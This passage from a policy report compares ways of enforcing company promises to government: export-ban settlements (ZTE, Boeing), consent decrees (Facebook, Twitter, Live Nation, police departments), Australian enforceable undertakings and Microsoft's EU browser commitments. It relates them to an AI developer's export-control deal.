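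Even a company that keeps challenging a restriction in court may have its case dismissed if the government lifts the restriction. In 2007, while an appeal by the arms maker U.S. Ordnance was pending, the State Department ended its policy of refusing the company export licences. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. Officials who doubt that an order will survive in court can therefore lift it and avoid a final ruling on the power they claimed.

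A court victory would have reduced *a*, the chance that the restriction returns regardless of what Anthropic does, and would have lowered the same risk for every other AI developer. Anthropic would have paid the legal fees and gone weeks without its best products, while competitors shared the benefit. If Anthropic had lost, the court would have confirmed a government power that had been in doubt. Settling was probably the sensible choice for the company, though other developers might reasonably wish it had sued.

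The unresolved legal doubt could make officials more cautious about sending a second letter, because the next company might fight it. The R Street Institute instead expects the export order to become a standing tool that any administration can use against any AI company, now that officials have used it this way once. R Street also noted that the President's June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler's testimony fits R Street's prediction. Asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

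### ZTE: the ban that came back

ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, depended heavily on American components. In March 2017 it admitted 380 export violations. It had conspired for years to supply Iranian telecoms networks with American equipment despite the US embargo, and had illegally shipped equipment to North Korea. Ninety-six of the violations were for trying to obstruct the investigation. ZTE had assigned employees to destroy or hide evidence, and made them sign agreements under which anyone who talked would owe the company 1 million yuan, about $150,000.

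ZTE settled with three parts of the US government for a combined $1.19 billion. The BIS share was a $661 million civil penalty, $300 million of which it suspended for seven years. BIS also imposed and suspended a seven-year denial of export privileges, which would cut ZTE off from American goods, software and technology. To avoid both suspended penalties, ZTE had to commit no further violations, submit six audit reports and answer officials' questions truthfully.

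ZTE made false statements about disciplining its staff, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told officials that it had punished or would punish 39 people linked to the violations. On February 2, 2018, BIS asked for their current positions, pay and bonuses. ZTE's outside lawyers admitted on March 6 that the letters contained false statements. The company had not sent the promised reprimands until about a month after BIS asked, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses.

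BIS notified ZTE on March 13 that it proposed to activate the suspended penalties. ZTE asked why it would risk a $300 million fine and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. It requested time to investigate this internally. BIS refused, pointing out that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the original investigation. It reasoned that if paying $892 million had not made the company truthful, another $300 million was unlikely to. On April 15, BIS activated the export ban for the full seven years.

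Suppose disciplining the employees would have cost ZTE $10 million and the ban $10 billion. ZTE should then have kept its word unless it put the chance of being caught and banned below one in a thousand. This ignores the chance that it would be banned whatever it did. Its managers may have broken the promise because they thought nobody would ask for payroll records. It may also be that nobody made this calculation for the company as a whole, and that the managers involved cared more about colleagues' bonuses than about a remote danger to shareholders. A larger penalty would have done little about either problem, but an earlier request for the records might have prevented the lie.

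In early May ZTE announced that its major operating activities had ceased because of the ban. BIS had meant the ban to last seven years, but after 28 days, on May 13, President Trump wrote that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get the company back into business, and complained of "Too many jobs in China lost." He did this against the advice of US law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to Thompson Hine (2018).

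Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced a new settlement on June 7. ZTE would pay $1 billion and place another $400 million in escrow with a bank, and BIS could claim that money after a further breach. With the $361 million ZTE had paid in 2017, the BIS penalty came to $1.761 billion. ZTE also had to replace its board and senior leadership within 30 days, as PBS reported. It had to pay for a compliance team that BIS would choose and that would answer to BIS for ten years. In August the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) named Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, to lead the team as special compliance coordinator.

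BIS ended the ban on July 13, 89 days after activating it, in its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). It suspended a new ten-year ban for a ten-year probation. Fortune's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018) reported that Ross had said on television, "We still retain the power to shut them down again". The Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the original ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final law and limited federal purchases of ZTE equipment instead.

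ZTE's record since then is mixed. In March 2022, the federal judge in Texas supervising ZTE's separate criminal probation found that the company had violated it through a visa fraud scheme. He imposed no further penalty and let the probation end on schedule. The Commerce Department did not activate its own ban, though visa fraud is not an export violation and may not have been grounds for doing so. Reuters reported in December 2025 that ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle US allegations of bribery abroad. The compliance team's job was to monitor exports, so neither episode is strong evidence of how well it did so.

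### Boeing: the breach that led to another deal

Boeing's suspended penalty was a criminal prosecution. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On January 7, 2021, the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States, because Boeing employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the aircraft's flight control software. The same day, the department and Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the department promised to drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions for a set period.

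Boeing agreed to pay a little over $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. It also promised to strengthen its compliance programme and report to prosecutors for three years. The department did not require an independent monitor, so it relied largely on what Boeing told it.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department told the court on May 14 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate programme for preventing and detecting fraud. Boeing disagreed. The finding concerned the compliance programme, not the panel, but given the timing, the department probably would not have looked as closely without the accident.

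The department could now prosecute Boeing on the original charge. It offered a plea deal instead, which Boeing accepted in July 2024. The company would plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on safety and compliance, and work under an independent monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal on December 5, 2024. He objected to a clause about diversity in the choice of the monitor and to the court's small role in choosing and supervising the monitor.

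In May 2025, under a new administration, the two sides returned with new terms that dropped the guilty plea. Under a non-prosecution agreement, Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion: the $243.6 million penalty, $444.5 million more for the families, and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality. It would hire a compliance consultant in place of the independent monitor. The Justice Department argued that the agreement secured immediate benefits and avoided the risks of a trial. Many families opposed it. O'Connor dismissed the criminal case on November 6, 2025, writing that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the authority to refuse it.

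### What the two cases suggest about r

| | ZTE | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended penalty | Seven-year export ban and $300m | Criminal prosecution |
| Breach found | False statements about disciplining staff | Inadequate programme against fraud |
| Who could carry out the threat | BIS alone | Prosecutors, and then a court |
| What happened to the threat | Ban in force for 89 days | No trial and no conviction |
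| Price of the new deal | $1bn paid, $400m in escrow, new leadership, compliance team | More than $1.1bn paid or invested, compliance consultant |

For ZTE, r was high. BIS activated the ban 33 days after giving notice and needed no judge or jury. But the government was unwilling to keep the ban in place, which matters to a company estimating L, its loss if the restriction returns. After 2018, a large company with powerful friends could reasonably plan for a ban of a few months followed by an expensive settlement. That is still a severe punishment. ZTE lost its leadership and paid more in the second settlement than in the first, so the episode gives other companies little reason to expect a light penalty for breaking a promise to BIS.

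Boeing's case suggests a much lower r for the specific penalty the government had threatened. Prosecutors had the charge ready and had announced the breach, but they still settled without a conviction. A trial would have taken a long time, and they might have lost. Boeing is also one of the country's largest defence contractors and exporters, and a conviction could have complicated its government contracts. The chance of some government response was evidently high, since Boeing paid heavily for the new deal. A company in the same position should therefore expect consequences for a breach, but probably payments and supervision rather than the penalty set out in the original agreement.

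Two cases are too few to estimate a probability, and these two probably make governments look more willing to act than they usually are. Both are well known because officials announced a breach. Outsiders seldom hear about breaches that officials notice but don't act on.

Like the ZTE ban, an is-informed letter faces few obstacles once officials decide to impose the restriction. Kessler confirmed that BIS can send one without the agreement of other departments, and judges are unlikely to stop it. That raises r, but it also raises a, because the same official can act just as easily against a company that has kept its promises. BIS's wider conduct, however, suggests it is reluctant to impose new restrictions. By the July hearing, it had added no company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 by one think tank's count, while asking Congress to increase its enforcement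 budget from $122 million to $301 million.

Anthropic's deal also lacks the smaller penalty that the government built into ZTE's. BIS can claim all or part of the $400 million in escrow without stopping ZTE's business, so it could plausibly do so after a minor breach. Lutnick took no deposit from Anthropic, but he could send a narrower letter than the first, since his June 26 exemptions showed that the department can adjust a licence requirement customer by customer. A letter that covered only a few countries would disrupt everyone less, so officials would be more willing to send it. But unless Anthropic has since found a reliable way to check who its users are, even that letter might force it to switch the model off for everyone.

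## Consent decrees: promises backed by a court or agency order

Lutnick can restrict Anthropic's models again with one letter, and Anthropic can neglect its promises without disobeying a court. A consent decree binds both sides more strongly. The company owes its promises to a judge as well as to the government, and the government needs the judge's approval before it can demand more. In principle, this raises r, the chance of a response to a detected breach, and lowers a, the risk that a company faces even if it complies. But companies have violated some of the best-known orders for years before anyone penalized them.

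### From complaint to termination

A decree starts with a complaint, in which government lawyers say what the defendant did and which law it broke. Often the two sides have already agreed on terms and file the complaint and settlement together. A judge decides whether to enter the settlement as an order. In federal antitrust cases, the Tunney Act gives the public 60 days to comment, and the judge must then decide whether the settlement serves the public interest.

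Once the decree is in force, the defendant reports on its progress. Many of the most detailed decrees cover local police departments. According to Walker (2022), in *The Justice Department's Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017*, the judge usually appoints a monitor, in practice a team of experts, who publishes regular reports, advises the department and often recommends extending the decree. In two known cases, monitors exposed open resistance by managers and even some police chiefs.

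If the defendant breaks the decree, the government can ask the judge to hold it in contempt, and the judge can fine the defendant until it complies. The government only has to prove that the defendant disobeyed the order, which is usually easier than proving a new violation of the underlying law. But judges do not normally punish conduct that the order did not clearly forbid, so Anthropic's promise to "work diligently" would be nearly unenforceable.

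Either side can ask the judge to change the terms. The leading case is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). In 1979 Suffolk County agreed to a decree promising people awaiting trial single cells in a new Boston jail. The number of detainees outgrew the plans, and the sheriff asked to put two men in some of the cells. The Supreme Court held that whoever wants a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and must propose new terms suited to that change. A party normally cannot rely on events it expected when it signed. The ruling relaxed a test from a 1932 antitrust case, which some courts had read as requiring proof of a "grievous wrong".

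Lutnick decides for himself whether circumstances have changed, but under a consent decree the government would have to present its evidence to a court. The *Rufo* test would also constrain an AI developer. The developer could easily show that its models had changed since it signed, but if its promises covered future models, it could hardly claim that it hadn't expected new ones.

Some decrees end on a fixed date. Police decrees nominally last five years but usually continue until the department has met about 95% of the requirements for at least two years. The Los Angeles police decree, for example, ran from 2001 to 2013.

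### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can make a settlement binding without a judge by issuing its own administrative order once the company has agreed to terms. The order matters because the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation, as Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains. A company that deceives its users once may only have to promise to stop, but it can face a large penalty if it breaks that promise.

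If a company violates an agency's order, the government has to sue for the penalty, because a judge can hold the company in contempt only if a court issued the order. The FTC can, however, reopen its own order and propose stricter terms after hearing the company's objections, so an FTC order gives a company less protection against new demands than a court decree does.

### Facebook: seven years to a penalty

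Facebook's 2012 order barred it from misrepresenting how it protected and shared users' personal information. According to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*, the order also required a reasonable privacy programme, which an outside assessor had to examine every two years.

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers did that work and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated effectively in the two years to February 2017. But Facebook had known since December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained users' data through a quiz app. In that episode, third-party apps harvested data on up to 87 million people, according to *Facebook's $5B FTC penalty after Cambridge Analytica*. An assessor who checks whether a company follows its own procedures can honestly pass the company even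 if those procedures miss the main danger.

On July 24, 2019, the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the order, accept new restrictions and change its corporate structure. The payment was roughly a month of Facebook's revenue. Consumer Reports (2019) welcomed the action but said it was not enough to make a real difference, and called on Congress to give the FTC more authority and resources.

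In May 2023 the FTC said that Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, had not fully complied with the tightened order either. It proposed to bar Meta from profiting from data on users under 18, and from launching new products until an assessor had confirmed that its privacy programme met the order. Meta went to court, arguing that the agency could not rewrite a settlement on its own.

To Meta, this looked like the second demand that Schelling warned about, because it had paid $5 billion and thought it knew its obligations. The FTC answered that Meta had broken its promises again and so had no claim to be left alone. Both complaints would recur in any AI bargain that officials can reopen by themselves, and it would help to have someone else decide between them.

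### Twitter: a new owner and an old order

Twitter's 2011 order followed two data breaches that the FTC blamed on poor security. It prohibited the company from misrepresenting how well it protected private information, according to TV Technology's *Twitter Fined $150M for Violating User Privacy*. From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter told users it was collecting their phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, but did not say it would also use the information for advertising (dates from the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter to pay $150-million penalty over alleged failures to protect user data*, 2022). More than 140 million people supplied a phone number or email address on that basis, according to EPIC's *FTC Penalizes Twitter for Deceptively Using User Data* (2022).

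In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and set up a stronger compliance programme, according to the Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty*. The penalty was about a dollar per user and came nine years after the conduct began. If Twitter in 2013 had valued a dollar lost a year later at 80 cents, as in the earlier discounting example, even a certain penalty of $150 million nine years later would have mattered to it about as much as $20 million due at once. The advertising would not have had to earn much for the breach to look worthwhile.

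Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Within about two weeks, the executives in charge of privacy, information security and compliance had resigned. The company's consent order still applied because it bound the company regardless of who owned it. In 2023, X asked a federal court to end or loosen the order, and a magistrate judge refused.

In February 2024 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, wrote to Congress that Musk, in his first months as owner, had told staff to give outside writers full access to the company's systems. Security employees limited that access because they feared it would violate the order. Khan had an interest in showing that the order worked, so her account warrants some caution. If it is accurate, employees were able to resist a new owner by pointing to a legal duty. Staff at an AI company whose new chief executive disliked the old promises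 would have a much weaker argument if those promises existed only in a blog post and a letter from a commerce secretary.

### Live Nation: a decree extended after repeated violations

In 2010, the Justice Department allowed the concert promoter Live Nation to merge with the ticket seller Ticketmaster under a ten-year court decree. The decree prohibited the merged company from retaliating against concert venues that used another ticket seller. Live Nation repeatedly violated this ban, according to the department's *Justice Department Will Move to Significantly Modify and Extend Consent Decree*. The violations began shortly after the decree took effect and continued until at least March 2019, according to a department memorandum quoted in INTIX's *DOJ Claims Live Nation 'Repeatedly Violated' Consent Decree, Then Extends It* (2020).

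In December 2019 the department and Live Nation agreed to extend the decree, which was due to expire in July 2020, by five and a half years. The department did not ask for the merger to be undone. Live Nation paid the government's costs, but the announced terms included no fine for the earlier violations. The amended decree stated explicitly that threatening to withhold even some concerts from a venue because of its choice of ticket seller was a violation. It also added an independent monitor and an automatic penalty of $1 million per violation. The automatic penalty probably raised r, because officials no longer had to argue over the amount, but L for a single violation was tiny, since Live Nation's 2018 revenue of about $10.8 billion came to more than $1 million an hour.

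In May 2024 the department stopped relying on the decree alone. It sued Live Nation under antitrust law, together with 39 state attorneys general and the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The trial opened in Manhattan in March 2026, and the department settled a week later. Under the terms listed in *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026), Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster, sell 13 venues, cap some fees and set up a $280 million fund for the states' claims. The restrictions on retaliation would run for another eight years.

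Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia continued the case without the department. On April 15 the jury found for them on every claim and set the average overcharge at $1.72 per ticket, which the law triples. The department still defends its deal, arguing that it would help artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*.

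As of November 24, 2026, Judge Arun Subramanian had not ruled on the federal settlement or on Live Nation's attempts to overturn the verdict. State attorneys general want him to examine White House contacts that preceded the settlement, much as other states did over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks. The states will also ask him to split the company at a trial on remedies, which could begin in February 2027. Live Nation plans to appeal, so any break-up is unlikely before 2028.

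In the Live Nation case, the states had their own right to sue, so the Justice Department could not end the case by settling. Anthropic, however, faces only the federal government on export controls. If the Commerce Department loses interest in the June promises, no state attorney general can reimpose a federal licence requirement.

### The evidence from police departments

The Facebook, Twitter and Live Nation orders are well known partly because the companies disobeyed them. A company that obeys an order for 20 years makes no news, so these three cases cannot show how often such orders fail. Studies of American police departments offer a fairer test, because some of them cover every department the government dealt with, whatever the outcome.

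A 1994 law lets the Justice Department sue police departments that show a pattern of violating people's rights. Walker reports that by 2017 the Justice Department had investigated 69 agencies and settled with 40 of them. Half of those settlements were court decrees, and the rest were memoranda of agreement, which courts do not enforce. However, the memoranda for Washington and Cincinnati allowed the Justice Department to ask a judge to convert them into decrees.

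Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police consent decrees and section 1983 civil rights litigation*, counted federal civil rights suits before, during and after federal oversight of police in 23 places, on the theory that better policing should produce fewer suits. The average number filed per year fell by 23% to 36%, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Improving Police's *Do federal consent decrees improve local police departments* (2017). Filings started to rise again once a decree ended. The researchers warned that other causes could explain the fall. Walker also objects that these suits are a tiny and unrepresentative share of all litigation over police misconduct.

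Goh (2020) used a more objective outcome, the number of people killed by police. She compared data from 2000 to 2016 for more than 900 departments, including 36 that had experienced some federal intervention.

| Federal intervention | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Investigation opened | 27% fewer |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | 29% fewer |
| Consent decree without a monitor | No significant change |
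| Letter of recommendations, with no legal force | 85% more |

Goh does not know why deaths rose after the letters, but suggests that departments may have seen them as a mild punishment. This is consistent with Walker's account of Miami and Cleveland, which both received letters under President George W. Bush and where the Justice Department later had to return and obtain enforceable agreements. But with only 36 departments spread across several kinds of intervention, a few cities could change these percentages a lot, and the Justice Department did not assign monitors or letters at random. Goh's results are decent evidence that monitors help, but weak evidence that unenforced letters do harm.

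In *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, Chanin (2015) studied whether police reforms last. Of the 24 departments that came under formal federal reform between 1994 and 2008, 11 had reached substantial compliance, and only three of those were willing or able to share the data he needed. He combined their records on complaints and the use of force with interviews, but drew no causal conclusions because most of the records did not cover the period before the reforms.

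| City | Federal oversight | Complaints during oversight | Complaints afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1997–2002 | 556 allegations a year | 822 a year over the next six years |
| Washington | 2001–2008 | 563 allegations a year to 2007 | 1,259 in 2009 |
| Cincinnati | 2002–2007 | Falling by 2006 | 36% fewer excessive-force allegations in 2012 than in 2006 |

Pittsburgh is the clearest failure, because complaints rose after oversight ended while the police disciplined fewer officers and the city's crime rates fell. In 2006, a new mayor replaced Robert McNeilly, the police chief who had carried out the reforms. Officers used force an average of 1,033 times a year from 2003 to 2005 and 1,427 times a year from 2006 until 2012. Chanin could not prove that the change of chief caused the increase, but many of the department's worst problems came after McNeilly left.

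The evidence from Washington is less clear. Complaints jumped, but the city had made it easier to complain, and payouts in ordinary lawsuits over police force kept falling. Walker describes a follow-up eight years after oversight ended. It found no sign that excessive force had become a problem again, but the police had loosened their reporting rules and investigated incidents less well.

In Cincinnati, police use of force fell by 46% between 2002 and 2012, and Chanin found little or no backsliding six years after the federal agreement ended. But by 2018, according to Walker, the city had abandoned its commitment to the wider agreement with community groups that accompanied the federal one.

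Pittsburgh had a court decree, while Washington and Cincinnati had memoranda. Three cities are too few to show that the legal form makes no difference, especially since both memoranda carried the threat of being converted into court decrees. But the court order evidently could not protect Pittsburgh's reforms after the court ended its oversight. What happened next depended heavily on who ran the department and whether city leaders still cared.

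These studies partly answer the objection about famous failures. Goh, and Powell and colleagues, did not pick departments because their decrees had collapsed, and they found improvement while oversight lasted, at least where a monitor was present. Facebook and Live Nation alone would therefore probably make decrees look less effective than they are. The objection does less to weaken the evidence that reforms fade. Departments proud of their records had more reason to share data with Chanin, so his sample may well lean towards success, yet he still found a serious decline in one of three cities and worrying signs in another.

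No similar study measures how most companies behave under FTC orders, so the three company cases can't give a failure rate. They do show that enforcement can be slow. Facebook was penalized seven years after its order and Twitter eleven years after its own, and the Justice Department took nine years to publicly accuse Live Nation of breaking its decree. Enforcement that slow would come far too late for AI models that developers replace every few months.

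### From police departments to AI companies

A police chief has to change how hundreds or thousands of officers behave when managers can't see them. At an AI company, a few teams can decide how to test a model and when to release it. That should make a promise easier to carry out but easier to abandon, since a single executive could quickly cancel a testing programme.

Competition makes police consent decrees a less reassuring comparison for AI commitments. An AI company that delays a release for government testing can lose business to rivals every week. Police departments have no such competitors, so the company has a stronger reason to cut back once monitoring ends. The direct cost of oversight matters less. Seattle had spent $32.5 million on its decree by November 2017, which was a real burden for a city but would be minor for a leading AI developer.

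Police reformers also had better data. Cities already counted complaints, lawsuits and uses of force, however badly, and a researcher could compare the counts across years. An AI company could report how many jailbreaks it found, but that count might rise because its models had become less safe or because its staff were searching harder. Washington's complaint figures are ambiguous in the same way, but an AI company's product would also be changing, which would make its counts harder to compare over time.

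The percentages from the police studies do not transfer to AI safety commitments. The importance of monitors and leadership probably does, because both concern how large organisations treat duties that outsiders impose on them. Resentment may transfer too. In a survey about a year after most of Pittsburgh's decree ended, officers understood the aims of the reforms but strongly resented the process, and very few thought it had improved their work.

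The researchers who ran that survey concluded that Pittsburgh's main reforms had outlasted the decree. They were probably right about what they saw in 2003 and early 2004, when McNeilly was still chief. Chanin proposed periodic outside reviews after a decree ends, instead of a single declaration that the department has reformed. Less than three months after lifting the controls, Lutnick said that Anthropic had done what the government asked, but the same people were still in charge on both sides.

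## Enforceable undertakings: promises accepted by a regulator

A consent decree needs a judge's approval, but Australian regulators can get a legally binding promise without going to court first. The company offers a written promise, the regulator accepts and publishes it, and a judge becomes involved only if the regulator believes the company has broken it. Anthropic likewise offered its June promises and Lutnick accepted them, but no statute gave him the power to enforce them.

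### How the Australian system works

Australia adopted undertakings because its competition regulator had been making deals much like the June one. According to Nehme's *Enforceable Undertaking* (2010), before 1993 the regulator often decided against tough action once a company had negotiated a settlement, but it was doubtful whether anyone could enforce those settlements. After two parliamentary committees recommended a statutory power, Parliament enacted section 87B of what is now the Competition and Consumer Act. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) uses that power today. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, has had a similar power since 1998, now in section 93AA of the ASIC Act.

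Neither regulator can force a company to offer an undertaking, and neither has to accept one. Australia's paper for the OECD (2016) stresses that the ACCC, not a court, decides whether to accept an undertaking.

The ACCC (2024) requires terms that are unambiguous and can be monitored, and "work diligently" would not meet that requirement. It also rejects statements that play down the conduct for public relations purposes, which would rule out much of what Anthropic published about the jailbreak in June. It usually wants an admission that the company broke the law or probably did, but it can accept an undertaking even when nobody is likely to have broken the law, as long as the matter falls within its powers. ASIC is stricter. Under its current guide, *Court enforceable undertakings* (2021), it first needs reason to believe that someone has broken the law.

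On paper, the company gets little in return. The ACCC refuses any term that imposes obligations on it or limits its right to sue later, and ASIC gives up only the specific enforcement action it has agreed to settle. Undertakings therefore do more to make the company keep its promises than to lower a, the chance that a company suffers even if it complies. Still, an Australian regulator would usually have to persuade a court before it could punish a compliant company, while Lutnick could do so without going to court.

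A company can change or withdraw its undertaking only with the regulator's consent. ASIC generally agrees to a change only if it preserves the spirit of the original, if the original has become impossible to carry out, or if circumstances have changed materially. Both regulators keep public registers. ASIC leaves an undertaking on its register even after the company has fulfilled it, and announces any breach it learns of.

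If the regulator suspects a breach, it can apply to a court. The judge can order the company to keep its promise, to pay over as much as it gained from the breach, to compensate anyone it harmed, or to do anything else the judge considers appropriate. Breaking the undertaking does not itself carry a civil penalty. *Too Soft or Too Severe?* (Hardy and Howe, 2013) makes this point about the similar undertakings used in employment law.

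Repayment alone cannot deter a company that has some hope of escaping notice, because the repayment never exceeds the gain, however large the sum. The invented company whose promise costs $50 million a year saves $50 million by breaking it, and the court can take back no more than that. With a 0.5 chance of detection, the company expects to repay at most $25 million. The rest of the deterrent has to come from compensation, legal costs and bad publicity, or from the regulator suing over the original conduct, a right the ACCC's template reserves. A company that defies a judge's order to comply also risks contempt.

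Regulators have seldom needed or chosen to go to court to enforce an undertaking. In *Statutory undertakings* (2015), Alan Robertson, then a federal judge, counted only a small number of court cases under section 87B and similar laws. In a more recent case, ASIC sued a Ms Thorne for breaking her undertaking. She agreed to court orders requiring her to comply with it, and the court also told her to write to affected consumers.

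### Whether companies keep their word

Christine Parker's 2004 study of the ACCC, *Restorative Justice in Business Regulation?*, dealt with two opposite complaints, which Hardy and Howe summarise. Some critics regard undertakings as a "soft option" that gives offenders another chance when punishment would work better. Others consider them unfair to the accused, because regulators have broad discretion and courts seldom check it. Hardy and Howe also cite Parker for the more favourable view that undertakings at least partly achieve restorative justice, in which an offender works with the regulator and the victims to repair the harm.

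In 2015 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) looked for cases in which ASIC had treated a company differently because of its size, and found none. This counts against the idea that the two complaints could both be right about different companies, because small firms might sign whatever the regulator drafts while banks with large legal departments negotiate mild terms.

The ANAO reviewed all 53 undertakings that ASIC accepted between January 2012 and June 2014, which made up 3% of ASIC's enforcement actions in that period. The auditors judged ASIC's monitoring adequate in 44 cases and found no evidence of monitoring in seven. In four cases the company or person had failed to meet an obligation, and in another seven they had met one late, but ASIC already knew about all eleven.

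About a fifth of the cases involved a failure or delay, and most of these were minor. Three of the four outright failures concerned training courses, and one of the people involved could not afford the fees. But the auditors worked mainly from information that ASIC already held, so, as they acknowledged, they were unlikely to find breaches that ASIC had missed. If someone promised to stay out of financial services and then took a job with a financial firm, ASIC would probably hear about it only from a complaint.

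The most serious breach came to light when a member of the public complained that a person who had promised not to manage companies was helping to run one. ASIC believed a breach had occurred but decided that it had too little evidence and that the risk to the public was limited. It sent a letter reminding the person of the obligation.

In her doctoral thesis, *Enforceable undertakings*, Nehme had reached a similar conclusion about monitoring from a larger set of cases, the 286 undertakings that ASIC accepted between 1998 and 2008. She found that ASIC was more reactive than proactive, so monitoring relied heavily on companies regulating themselves. She still preferred undertakings to ordinary settlements, which are less transparent. In a later comparison of 18 Australian regulators, she noted heavy criticism of undertakings as opaque and lacking accountability in some settings.

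A regulator can check a company without hiring more officials by making the company pay for an independent expert. Thirty of the 53 undertakings in the ANAO's review required one. The experts seem to have been reasonably independent, since 18 of the 35 reports that the auditors read identified at least one major problem. ASIC had also turned down the company's first choice of expert in four of the ten cases where it recorded its reasons, twice because the person was too close to the company. But the experts examined whether the company had kept its undertaking in only two of the 30 cases. In 27, they reviewed either its compliance with the law or its internal systems.

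Parker (2003), in *Regulator-required corporate compliance program audits*, found that such audits worked mainly as a management review that encouraged better compliance. Auditors tended to study management systems without investigating harm to consumers and investors. Facebook's privacy assessments failed in much the same way. Parker also suggested that the audits may influence managers partly because everyone believes the audits verify compliance, whether or not they can.

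Close supervision is possible but takes a lot of work. After ASIC accepted an undertaking from Macquarie Equities, a large financial advice firm, in January 2013, it assigned the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff to it. For two years, they met the company and its expert, often several times a week, and asked the expert to run extra tests. ASIC could hardly have supervised all 53 undertakings this closely.

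Some evidence suggests that undertakings influence companies that have not signed one. In a pilot study that ASIC commissioned, most interviewees at financial firms said that a competitor's undertaking had deterred their own organisation (UNSW 2018). They worried about the cost, their reputation and outside experts intruding on the business. The study was small, and executives have reason to tell researchers hired by a regulator that they take its sanctions seriously. Their dislike of outside experts is the most believable answer because it doesn't make them look good.

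### The banking inquiry

In 2018 a Royal Commission led by the former High Court judge Kenneth Hayne investigated misconduct by Australian banks and other financial firms. It heard that companies had charged customers for advice they never received, and had sometimes charged customers who had died. In his interim report that September, Hayne criticised ASIC for rarely taking large firms to court. He found that ASIC had too often settled for an infringement notice or an undertaking after long negotiations, and that a company might admit only that ASIC had reasonable "concerns" about its conduct.

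Hayne's final report, in February 2019, recommended that ASIC begin each case by asking whether a court should decide the consequences. ASIC had already adopted the slogan "Why not litigate?" and later created a separate enforcement office. Undertakings fell out of favour. *ASIC reinforces how far EUs are out of favour*, in the trade publication Money Management, reported the complaint that undertakings too often carried no penalty.

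ASIC dropped the slogan in 2021, after the government issued new expectations that put more weight on economic recovery. But its November 2021 guide kept part of the lesson. When an undertaking finally resolves a matter, ASIC now generally requires the company to admit that it broke specific provisions of the law. It will not usually accept an undertaking for deliberate or highly reckless misconduct. If an undertaking requires an expert, ASIC has to approve the appointment and can see everything the company and the expert write to each other, including about fees. It then publishes either a summary of the expert's final report or a statement that refers to its findings. Both regulators still accept undertakings. ASIC's *Court enforceable undertakings register* includes one from the investment company Netwealth in 2025, and in January 2026 the ACCC announced one from the software company WiseTech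 over an acquisition.

Hayne mainly criticised ASIC's choice of which cases to settle, so his criticism does not contradict the ANAO's finding that ASIC mostly handled its undertakings well. An agency can draft careful terms and follow them up, and still be wrong to negotiate with a bank it should have sued. His criticism is also relevant to r, the chance that officials act on a breach, because if banks know that ASIC dislikes going to court, they will expect it to be equally reluctant when they break an undertaking.

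ASIC's insistence on admissions would have slowed the June bargain and perhaps made it impossible. Anthropic, which denied any fault, might well have fought the order rather than make an admission. The ACCC's more flexible rules would suit an urgent safety dispute better, because they allow a binding promise while the two sides still disagree about fault.

### Microsoft's missing browser screen

European competition law has a similar procedure with a much heavier penalty. A company that the European Commission suspects of breaking the law can offer commitments. After consulting competitors and customers, the Commission can make the commitments binding without ruling on whether the company broke the law. If the company later breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover without having to prove the original case.

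In December 2009 Microsoft used this procedure to settle a dispute over Internet Explorer, the web browser it supplied with Windows. It promised that for five years it would show a screen offering a choice of browsers to European users who had Internet Explorer as their default. The screen appeared from March 2010 and worked as intended at first. By November 2010, people had used it to download 84 million browsers.

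From May 2011 to July 2012, the browser choice screen failed to appear for about 15 million users of a new version of Windows 7 who should have seen it. In December 2011, Microsoft told the European Commission in its annual report that it was complying. Microsoft later blamed a technical error and apologised. In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, the first time it had fined a company for breaking such a commitment.

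Nobody raised the alarm sooner, even though an official could easily have checked the promise by buying a new computer in a Brussels shop and switching it on. The Commission had appointed no outside monitor and relied on Microsoft's reports. Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, later admitted that this had been naive.

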